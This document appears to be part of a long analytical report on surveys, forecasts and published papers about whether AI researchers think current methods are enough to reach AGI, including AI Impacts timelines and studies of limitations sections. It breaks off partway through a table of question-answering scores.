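Marcus wrote as a dissenter when he announced in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but most of the language researchers who answered this survey two months later already rejected the strong claim that scaling would be enough. His remedy and tone set him apart. He may also have stood out because the people who disagreed with him most were building the largest models.

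### Is AGI inevitable?

The largest of these studies asked about methods only indirectly. In June and July 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 to take a survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyse 4,260 of the replies. They give the response rate as 7.6%, but that is the share who started:

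- 7,595 started: 7.6% of those invited
- 5,318 finished: 5.3%
- 4,260 entered the analysis: 4.3%

The difference isn't serious, because all three response rates are low. In each case, people with something to say about AI's role in society may have been more likely to reply. As with the AAAI survey, a larger sample wouldn't correct this bias.

The survey included the statement that AGI "is inevitable". Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This is compatible with the AAAI result, in which 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI, because the UCL statement mentions neither a method nor a date. Somebody who expects AGI in the next century, from a technique nobody has yet imagined, should agree that it is inevitable. A researcher who thinks today's methods are adequate might disagree because governments could forbid their use. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define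 AGI, so respondents used their own definitions. The result is not direct evidence about claim 4, but it is a reason not to treat doubt about scaling as doubt about AGI.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and assigned each of the 3,718 written answers to up to three categories. Three categories touch on the limits of current systems. Public misunderstanding of AI appeared in 5.4% of answers, hype in 5.1%, and performance (hallucinations and other failures of accuracy and robustness) in 4.0%. One respondent worried that people don't recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another worried that AI can "very confidently convey wrong information". Only 1.0% worried that progress might stall.

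The 4.0% is not the share of researchers who acknowledge that AI is unreliable, because the question allowed only one worry, and a person can know about hallucinations but be more afraid of fraud or unemployment. The most common category, at 10.6%, was malicious use, which requires AI to work well enough to be useful to criminals. Because these percentages rank worries and don't measure beliefs, the low figure for stalled progress might mean either that few people expect a stall or that few would mind one.

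Among respondents who didn't think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was. Worry about exaggeration therefore seems to go with doubts about where the technology is heading, although the survey can't show which comes first.

### Do company researchers see a clearer path?

All of these samples lean towards universities. Academics made up 73% of the NLP respondents, and 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. If people at AI companies think differently, the results may reflect academic opinion rather than the opinion of the whole field.

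The best evidence of a difference comes from interviews about whether AI could automate AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at "frontier companies" (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such companies, and nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. The remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits.

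Most of the frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path to that goal through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and more of them expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field's direction, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. But a professor from the same group described a doctoral student's work as a "humongous search" over design choices and saw no obstacle to automating it. Fifteen of the 25, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

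Interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Company researchers cited their experience of watching several years of progress from the inside, and one recalled that arguments against further progress "just turned out to be false". They also said that their leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI, whereas an academic who raises it risks looking like a crank. A professor said that people in academia take a lack of criticism as a sign that "you don't know enough". Sceptics said that companies have a reason to overpromise because they answer to investors. Several people at the companies said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggested.

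If experience at a frontier company creates the confidence, people who have left should still have it, whereas if selection explains it, those who left may have been less convinced than those who stayed. The four former employees had mixed views, which is consistent with either explanation in so small a group.

The divide rests on very small groups. In a hypothetical split where six of the seven frontier researchers but only four of the nine academics saw a clear path, a gap at least that large, in that direction, would appear about one time in eight even if the place of work made no difference. Participants also weren't recruited at random. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants.

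The way Field and colleagues classified the answers is also a problem, though a less visible one. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each transcript and assign the speaker to a category. Their published example prompt, which concerns a different question, includes the type of organisation the speaker works for. If the prompt about the path to automation did the same, the classification wasn't blind, and Claude could have classified ambiguous answers from company researchers as optimistic because of where they worked. The first author developed the other categories alone, and no second person checked them. The divide is plausible and the quotations support it, but this study isn't a sound basis for estimating its size.

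### Could the divide explain the academic doubt?

Suppose the divide is real and very large. One can then ask how much of the AAAI result it could account for. About 19% of AAAI's respondents worked mainly in corporate research. Assume that the people who answered the question on AGI had the same mix of employers, and take the most extreme case, in which every corporate respondent thought that scaling would probably be enough. The other 81% must then have supplied all the doubt, so the share of doubters among them was

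0.76 / 0.81 ≈ 94%.

Doubters would be a minority of the whole field only if corporate researchers made up more than 47% of it. If 30% of corporate researchers were doubters, still far below the share in academia, that threshold would rise to about 65%. If half were doubters, no mix of the two groups could produce a majority for scaling. A tilt toward academics could easily have raised the figure by several points, but it could have created the majority of doubters only if almost no corporate researchers were doubters and they were about as numerous as everyone else.

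The NLP survey allows a more direct check of whether company researchers see scaling differently. Michael and colleagues correlated each answer with respondents' characteristics. Company researchers were much less likely than academics to think that private firms have too much influence (58% against 82%), and somewhat less likely to want more ideas from other sciences (68% against 85%). But the correlation between type of employer and the statement about scaling was not among the ten strongest, the weakest of which was 0.19. If the answers had been simply yes or no, a correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a gap of about 17 points, with about 30% of company researchers agreeing and 13% of the others. The real answers had more than two levels, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most company researchers in the sample also rejected the claim.

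The industry respondents were not necessarily the people who build frontier systems. "Industry" in a survey of NLP authors includes firms of every kind, and most industry respondents in this sample were expected to publish as part of their jobs. The people who train the largest models number a few thousand worldwide and increasingly keep their results to themselves. They could be nearly unanimous without shifting the results of a survey of the whole field by more than a point or two. So academic samples seem able to show what most AI researchers think, but not what the builders of frontier systems think.

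Sociologists of technology have found that certainty about a technology varies with how closely people work on it, a pattern that Donald MacKenzie developed from research on missile guidance and called the certainty trough. People who build a technology know its weak points and tend to be uncertain about it. People who rely on it or promote it without doing the detailed work are the most certain. Outsiders who distrust the enterprise are also uncertain.

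O'Donovan and colleagues say that their results support a related idea, that "distance lends enchantment". Their published comparisons do little to establish it. Most compare researchers with the British public, and the researchers were more positive, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. A proper test would have to compare researchers who train models with researchers who only use them. In one result that does fit the idea, people at firms were more likely than people at universities to name hype as their main worry (7% to 4%), so working at a company doesn't simply make people believe the publicity.

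The interviews seem to contradict the trough, since the frontier researchers were the more confident group. The trough could still hold if these researchers build one component and take the rest on trust, or if their employers selected them for confidence. It could also be a finding only about how well a technology works today, and not about forecasts. Karpathy fits it, because he has built such systems, uses them daily and complains about them in detail, but Pachocki is at least as close to the work and expects the present pace to continue. Being close to the work gives people better information about what fails now, which is claim 1. It is much less clear that it helps with claim 4, which depends on systems nobody has built yet.

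### The question that 2026 surveys leave out

No survey of machine-learning researchers carried out in 2026 appears to have asked whether current methods are sufficient for AGI. The closest surveys asked other people or a different question. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about the world of 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. They infer that this split "likely reflects" a disagreement about whether scaling will keep working, but an expert might equally expect AI to spread because models leak, or to stay concentrated because of export controls on chips.

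In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed its participants, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked when AGI would arrive but not how. The organisers' definition of AGI covered more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and one respondent commented that they expected robots to be the limiting factor. That person's date reflects the difficulty of building robots as much as any opinion about language models.

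Without a survey, authors rely on their own impressions of the field. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) asserts a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI. Sarma and colleagues (April 2026) call the sufficiency of scaling "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. Both can be right because they differ on what counts as part of the current approach. *From AGI to ASI* defines the paradigm as pretraining and fine-tuning that end in a model with frozen weights. It counts continual learning, better memory and training in interactive environments as "evolutions" of that paradigm, some of which AGI will need, and reserves "paradigm shift" for entirely new architectures or training procedures. The optimists Sarma and colleagues describe also allow for incremental improvements. Somebody who expects AGI from an LLM that keeps learning after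 its release could therefore belong to both the consensus in the first paper and the optimists in the second. To find out how many such people there are, a survey would have to ask about each addition separately.

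## Forecasting surveys and what their dates imply

Most large surveys of AI researchers collect predicted dates. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers when machines will outperform people at everything, and the Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to a standing panel. A date alone doesn't show whether a forecaster thinks current approaches are enough to get there.

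Let s be the probability a forecaster gives to current approaches being enough for AGI. Her chance of AGI by some year T is then

P(by T) = s × P(by T, if they are enough) + (1 − s) × P(by T, if they are not).

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that current approaches are enough for AGI but expects shortages of chips and electricity. She gives AGI a 55% chance by 2045 if current approaches are enough and 5% if they are not, so her total is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5% = 50%. A colleague gives current approaches only a 10% chance of being enough but is far more hopeful about new ideas. He gives AGI a 95% chance by 2045 if current approaches are enough and 45% if they are not, so his total is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%. Both would name 2045 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, although they strongly disagree about whether current approaches are enough (claim 4). A late date may also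 reflect an expectation that employers will adopt the technology slowly, rather than a view about the science.

A small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers do combine these opinions. Unlike most other surveys that year, it covered both dates and methods. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers. AGI here meant a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Yet 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

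Rounded to whole people, 68 of the 103 respondents chose one of the three early answers and 54 said AGI needed a breakthrough. Those add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers. Unless some of them thought AGI already existed and still needed a breakthrough, they expected the breakthrough within five years.

The poll is too small to show much else. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be almost 10 percentage points, so the poll doesn't establish that a majority wants a breakthrough. It also doesn't show that opinion has softened since the AAAI survey, because that survey was about scaling up an older set of methods.

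### The AI Impacts surveys

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which AI Impacts offered payment to one random group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. AI Impacts then offered everyone $50. In total, 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, answered at least one question.

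To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, which should keep delays by employers out of the forecasts. But they also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who followed that instruction had to account for future discoveries, so their forecasts can't be read as judgments of the methods available in 2023.

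A second group of 774 people forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
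| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It describes this on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, evidently by mistake, since its own 2023 survey was larger. The figures for 2024 come from a Hungarian report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which also reports that the response rate fell to 10%. Some accounts give 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022 because AI Impacts later recalculated the date after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

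The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts had also widened its list of venues from two to six, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones, so this doesn't explain the shift. Many respondents must have been impressed by what scaling had produced, but they could have been impressed without thinking scaling would be enough, and the money and people flowing into the field may have impressed them just as much.

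The December 2024 survey came at almost the same time as AAAI's, and the two populations overlap, since AAAI's own conference is one of the six venues. Respondents to the December survey gave even odds of HLMI within 18 years, while AAAI's respondents mostly doubted that scaling would produce AGI. The most natural way to reconcile the two results is that researchers expected new methods, though nobody put both questions to the same people. In a small poll at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference earlier in 2024, 37% expected AGI to take more than 20 years, which doesn't change this interpretation much.

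### How thousands of answers become one year

Each respondent to these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls.

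A gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so it can represent a sceptic who thinks HLMI may never arrive only as someone who expects it extremely late. And because AI Impacts averages probabilities, a minority can delay the published year considerably. That year is therefore not the one the typical respondent has in mind. For example, if 40% of respondents gave HLMI almost no chance before 2060, the average could reach 50% by then only if the other 60% gave it a chance of about 83%.

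### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

Respondents in 2023 put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI, and any attempt to infer their opinions about methods from these dates has to account for that gap. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since an occupation consists of tasks. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI.

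Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in the answers caused by the wording. An earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), suggests several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. People may think of "tasks" as desk work but of an "occupation" as including physical work, in which case FAOL would also require robots. They may also have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced the workers, despite being instructed otherwise.

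The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, like their own. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date for the whole economy.

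A more technical difference in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half fixed years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023, the first group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years and the second after 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the change in the forecast date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

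AI Impacts gives both versions of the question equal weight in each survey. It has also kept the questions nearly identical, so changes between surveys are better evidence than any single year's results. But answers that shift by decades with the phrasing don't reflect a firm belief about when HLMI will arrive, and it would be unwise to infer from them what researchers think of neural networks.

In a third approach, AI Impacts asked people how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then extrapolated from that pace. Someone who had seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years would have 20 years to go. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. The calculation doesn't account for acceleration or for the possibility that current methods can't cover the last part of the distance.

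### What respondents credit for past progress

In its question closest to the subject of methods, AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five things: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms.

Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. Scaling relies on three of the five inputs (cheaper computing, more data and more money), so the answers seem to favour scaling, narrowly, as the driver of the past decade's progress. Grace and colleagues emphasise that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and they consider the answers evidence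 against the common view that cheap computing explains most of the progress.

The answers may be unreliable. Suspiciously many people chose 0% or 100%, and 100% would mean that halving the funding, for instance, would have prevented all progress. The researchers suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

Even a clear answer would not settle claim 3. A person may believe that computing power produced most of the progress between 2013 and 2023 and still expect it to contribute much less from now on, because data will run short or the remaining problems are of a different kind. Sutskever's account of the field combines these views, describing an age of scaling that is now ending.

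### The dispute over asking for predictions

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2024, argue that surveys of predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". They say AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, which in their view undermines the value of its 2023 findings. They also note that the organisation focuses on existential risk. They prefer surveys in which scientists reflect on their own field, such as AAAI's.

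Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had already answered similar complaints. In *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), she concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She observes that researchers' forecasts differ so widely that most must be very inaccurate. But she argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is relying on a guess about the future, whether or not it admits this. She considers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people better than the unstated guesses of a few.

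Headlines that give a single year, such as 2047, conceal disagreement among forecasters, but the research mostly reports it. AI Impacts publishes a random selection of individual forecasts beside the average, and they are scattered over the whole century. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports spreads. Sarma and colleagues cite a question from the institute's 2025 survey about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

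The AAAI respondents who judged scaling "unlikely" to yield AGI were also making a prediction, though without a date. Claim 4 is about what future systems will be able to do, so any survey of opinion on it has to ask researchers to forecast.

Both sides also argue about whose respondents are more representative. Among people who finished the survey, the response rate was about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for the London team. AI Impacts probably got the much higher rate because it paid. Grace instead compares 15% with 4%, because she counts everyone who answered one question in her survey but only the people included in the final analysis of the London survey. She also criticises the London team for leaving out 20% of its completed surveys. In its own 2024 survey, AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 people who replied, or 23%, because it had invited them by mistake.

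Most of Grace's checks for non-response bias concern the survey's figures on human extinction, but one applies to its dates. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everybody else but were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey, as Portfolio reports. If these researchers are as optimistic as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest, their underrepresentation also makes the published date too late. Sarma and colleagues warn, however, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the date too early.

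### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. In a round between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

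The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert put the probability that this will happen at 80%. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, and their median year was 2047.

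It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century. For a single forecaster who holds both of the median views, the chance by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or 40%. By the same calculation it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. To find the year in which this forecaster reaches even odds, one needs the conditional probability to be 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the year is about 2057. All this describes an imaginary person, because the expert in the middle on the first question need not be in the middle on the second.

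The 2057 date is oddly late compared with the AI Impacts results. AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, although HLMI is in some respects harder to achieve than the Institute's AGI, because it includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than people. The later date may be partly because many of the panellists don't do AI research. The question also adds conditions unrelated to how AI works. A government could keep a capable system off the market, and a majority of panellists must agree that the system counts as AGI. Researchers have disagreed about what counts at least since 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived.

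Questions about what panellists will think are easy to misreport. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the Institute corrected its report on an earlier question after a complaint that it had made this mistake. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress fits best. That differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say so would give no chance to a majority saying so. The question about AGI asks for a probability, so it doesn't have this problem.

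### Forecasts that fell behind

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same panellists also predicted results on a test of software tasks by METR. METR's "80% time horizon" is the length of the tasks, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the measured horizon had covered

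(3.1 − 1.5) / (3.4 − 1.5) ≈ 84%

of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of December.

Part of this was a delay in measurement. METR may have published in May a result that Anthropic had achieved some time before, so the panellists were perhaps wrong about the present as much as the future. The panel has also raised its expectations more generally. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.20 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Both figures cover only people who answered both times, so a change of sample can't explain the increase.

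Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have likewise moved their HLMI forecasts earlier every time. If they had been making full use of the evidence, they should have moved them later about as often as earlier. But for 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, respondents to its later surveys before 2023 gave earlier dates for only 3 and later dates for 15. Researchers haven't always underestimated AI, and their recent mistakes don't guarantee that HLMI will also arrive earlier than they forecast.

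The panel's forecasts for METR's test are closer to an opinion about limits. A rise in the time horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, which implies doublings slowing to one every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown.

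The experts may therefore expect current approaches to yield less and less, as claim 3 would predict. They may equally be thinking of shortages of chips or money, or they may have answered two questions without checking that their answers were consistent. In the same round, the Institute asked a question much more directly related to methods, which was what will enable or block AGI by 2040, but it left the answers out of its published highlights.

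## What research papers say about limits

Unlike surveys and forecasts, papers show what researchers write about limits in their ordinary work, when nobody has asked them about AGI. In these papers, "limitation" can mean either a failing of language models that the researchers are studying or a weakness in the paper itself, such as having tested only English. Conferences increasingly ask authors to admit weaknesses in their own papers, and a researcher who does so may have no doubts about language models.

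### Counting the papers on failures

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, tried to measure how much research deals with the failings of LLMs. They collected 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most were preprints from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The other 18,578 came from the leading NLP venues and from ICLR, a general machine-learning conference. The researchers then narrowed the collection down:

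1. They compared 50 papers about LLMs with 50 about other subjects, looking for phrases that were much more common in the LLM papers. They repeated this as they added more papers, and whenever few new phrases turned up, they required a larger difference before accepting one. Of the whole collection, 64,110 papers had at least one of the resulting 90 phrases in the title or abstract.
2. An open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated how much each abstract discussed the limits of LLMs, from 0 (no mention of LLMs) to 5 (entirely about their limits), and copied out the relevant passages. The 14,648 papers with a rating of 3 or more counted as research on limits.
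3. Two programs grouped these papers by topic. HDBSCAN represents each passage as a point, with similar passages close together, and treats each dense cluster of points as a topic, so a paper has at most one. LlooM has a language model derive topics and decide which of them apply to each paper, so a paper can have several.

It may seem unwise to let a language model judge papers about the failings of language models. Kostikova and colleagues therefore had people rate 445 of the abstracts and measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

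κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A difference of two points between ratings counts four times as much as a difference of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. The human raters reached 0.75 with each other, and the model reached 0.74 with them, which is about as good as one could hope for. The standard itself is a little soft, because the raters started at 0.62 and refined their guidelines between rounds, and a master's student rated 195 of the abstracts alone. When the model was wrong, it more often saw too much discussion of limits than too little, so 14,648 may be somewhat high. (In one passage Kostikova and colleagues give 8,782 preprints on limits, where their table has 12,261. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier version.)

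About 10% of LLM papers dealt with limits in early 2022, and about a third did by 2025. At the conferences, the share peaked at nearly 38% in 2024 and then settled at around 35%. The number of papers on limits grew much faster than their share of LLM papers, mainly because research on LLMs grew. As a share of all preprints collected, LLM papers grew nearly eightfold and papers on limits grew 28-fold. Only the remaining factor of about 3.5 (28/8) reflects a greater focus on limits within LLM research.

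### Which limits they study

Kostikova and colleagues call reasoning the most studied limit. This holds for conference papers on limits, where reasoning accounted for 36% of papers under one clustering method, HDBSCAN, and 26% under another, LlooM. But 84% of all the papers on limits are preprints. Among those, reasoning (11%) ranked behind social bias (17%) and security risks (16%) under HDBSCAN, and second to a vague category called "trustworthiness" under LlooM. Generalisation and hallucination were also common topics.

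The grouping of papers by topic is less reliable than the rating. The two programs found similar large topics but often sorted individual papers differently. On preprints, HDBSCAN agreed only moderately with human readers (kappa 0.55 to 0.59). The order of the main topics is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Several of these topics have little to do with whether current methods can reach AGI. If a user can trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon, the model has a security problem, which would be worse in a more capable model. Social bias isn't a lack of intelligence either. Generalisation, which Marcus, Sutton and Sutskever all consider central, fell from about 35% of preprints on limits in spring 2022 to about 20%, while attention to security and to models that handle images increased. The fall doesn't show that models now generalise well, because, as Kostikova and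 colleagues warn, their trends measure researchers' attention and not the severity of a problem.

### Why researchers hold back

Authors choose what to admit about their own papers partly based on how they think reviewers will use it. For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers and six people from neighbouring fields, then surveyed four more researchers. They were developing exercises to help authors find and describe the limitations of their work, which they define as "drawbacks in the design or execution of research" that may affect its findings. Each of the 20 machine-learning researchers searched one of their own papers for limitations as if they hadn't yet published it.

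More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. One complained that reviewers can reject a paper for listing too few limitations or too many. Another left out some limitations that could matter to society, because other papers don't discuss such things. A third said that reviewers value general results, so "you want to overemphasize your generalizability".

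Researchers sometimes omit limitations for reasons that aren't tactical. Participants disagreed about what a limitation is. Some saw it as an unavoidable part of research, others as a sign of bad work. Junior researchers had more trouble recognising limitations, and advisers had told two of them that they listed too many. One participant objected on principle to speculating about what a study hadn't tested, and compared it to unchecked warnings for pregnant women that later turned out to be groundless.

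Researchers may know about limitations that their papers don't mention. Smith and colleagues recruited participants mostly through Twitter and personal contacts, and they suspect that these participants were more open about limitations than most of the field. If so, other researchers may leave out more of the limitations they know about.

### What authors write when they have to

In 2021 the NeurIPS conference introduced a checklist that encouraged authors to discuss limitations. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes it as a set of yes/no questions that authors answer and attach to their papers. One question is whether the main claims match the paper's contributions and scope (NeurIPS, *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, 2026). The accompanying guidance asks authors to state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction. NeurIPS (2026)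 tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically no reason to reject a paper, and that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. This instruction addresses the fear that Smith and colleagues found, but reviewers may not follow it.

The ACL conferences are stricter. ACL Rolling Review, which organises their reviewing, rejects without review any submission that lacks a section titled "Limitations". The section doesn't count towards the page limit, which had been another of the participants' complaints, and authors may not use it to add new results. Rolling Review made the section compulsory in December 2023, about a year after the EMNLP conference did.

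Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 limitations sections from papers at ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before it was required. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference to require it, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. The researchers used a language model to label each statement, after comparing its labels with human ones on a sample of 150 papers. The model did reasonably well, but the human labellers agreed with each other only moderately, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

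Authors mostly write about scope, meaning what they didn't test. About 30% of the sections mentioned it in 2020 and over 65% in 2025. Participants in the earlier interviews admitted to playing down a similar limitation, and the rule may have prompted authors to report it. But LLMs spread through the field in the same years, so there were also many more models that authors could leave untested. Thaeprasit and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes.

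Among admissions about scope, the fastest-growing is that researchers tested only certain models and their findings may not hold for larger ones. In a paper that reports a failure, this amounts to not asserting claim 3, that scaling won't remove the failure. In a paper that offers a remedy, it means that larger models may not need the remedy or may not respond to it. The researchers who work most closely on particular failures are often careful not to predict how scaling will affect those failures.

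Limitations sections are short. At EMNLP 2025, the median section was 139 words long, and sections gave three different limitations on average. Authors also soften the limitations they admit. When the statement right after a limitation is not another limitation, it is a plan for future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% when the statements in each section are shuffled at random. Claims of strong performance also come just before a limitation more often than chance would predict (18% against 12%). These differences are real but modest. Ninety papers from 2025 had a section with no explicit limitation, and some of these sections listed only future work.

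Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024), in *LimGen*, noticed the same habit when they manually reviewed 60 papers. But they found that in more than half of the papers, a reader couldn't easily have inferred the stated limitation from the rest of the text, so some of these disclosures are evidently useful.

Papers written entirely at large companies mentioned scope somewhat less often than papers with no large company involved (57% against 64%). Thaeprasit and colleagues report no other significant differences between the two groups. These sections don't show the divide between companies and universities over the path to automated AI research, but there is no reason to expect it there, since authors use them to discuss their own experiments.

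### When papers overstate failures

Many of the researchers surveyed worry about hype, and one natural response is to stress what systems can't do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argues that his colleagues in NLP often take this too far and make current systems sound less capable than they are. He accepts that hype is real and harmful, but complains that researchers police exaggerated claims of success much more carefully than exaggerated claims of failure.

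His main example is the experiment by Jia and Liang that Marcus used in 2018, in which distracting sentences misled question-answering systems. The result was recent when Marcus cited it, but other researchers kept citing it for years, often without saying which systems had failed. A prize-winning 2020 paper used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although newer models had by then done much better on the same questions. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a system's answers match the correct ones.

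| System | Year | Original passages | With distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

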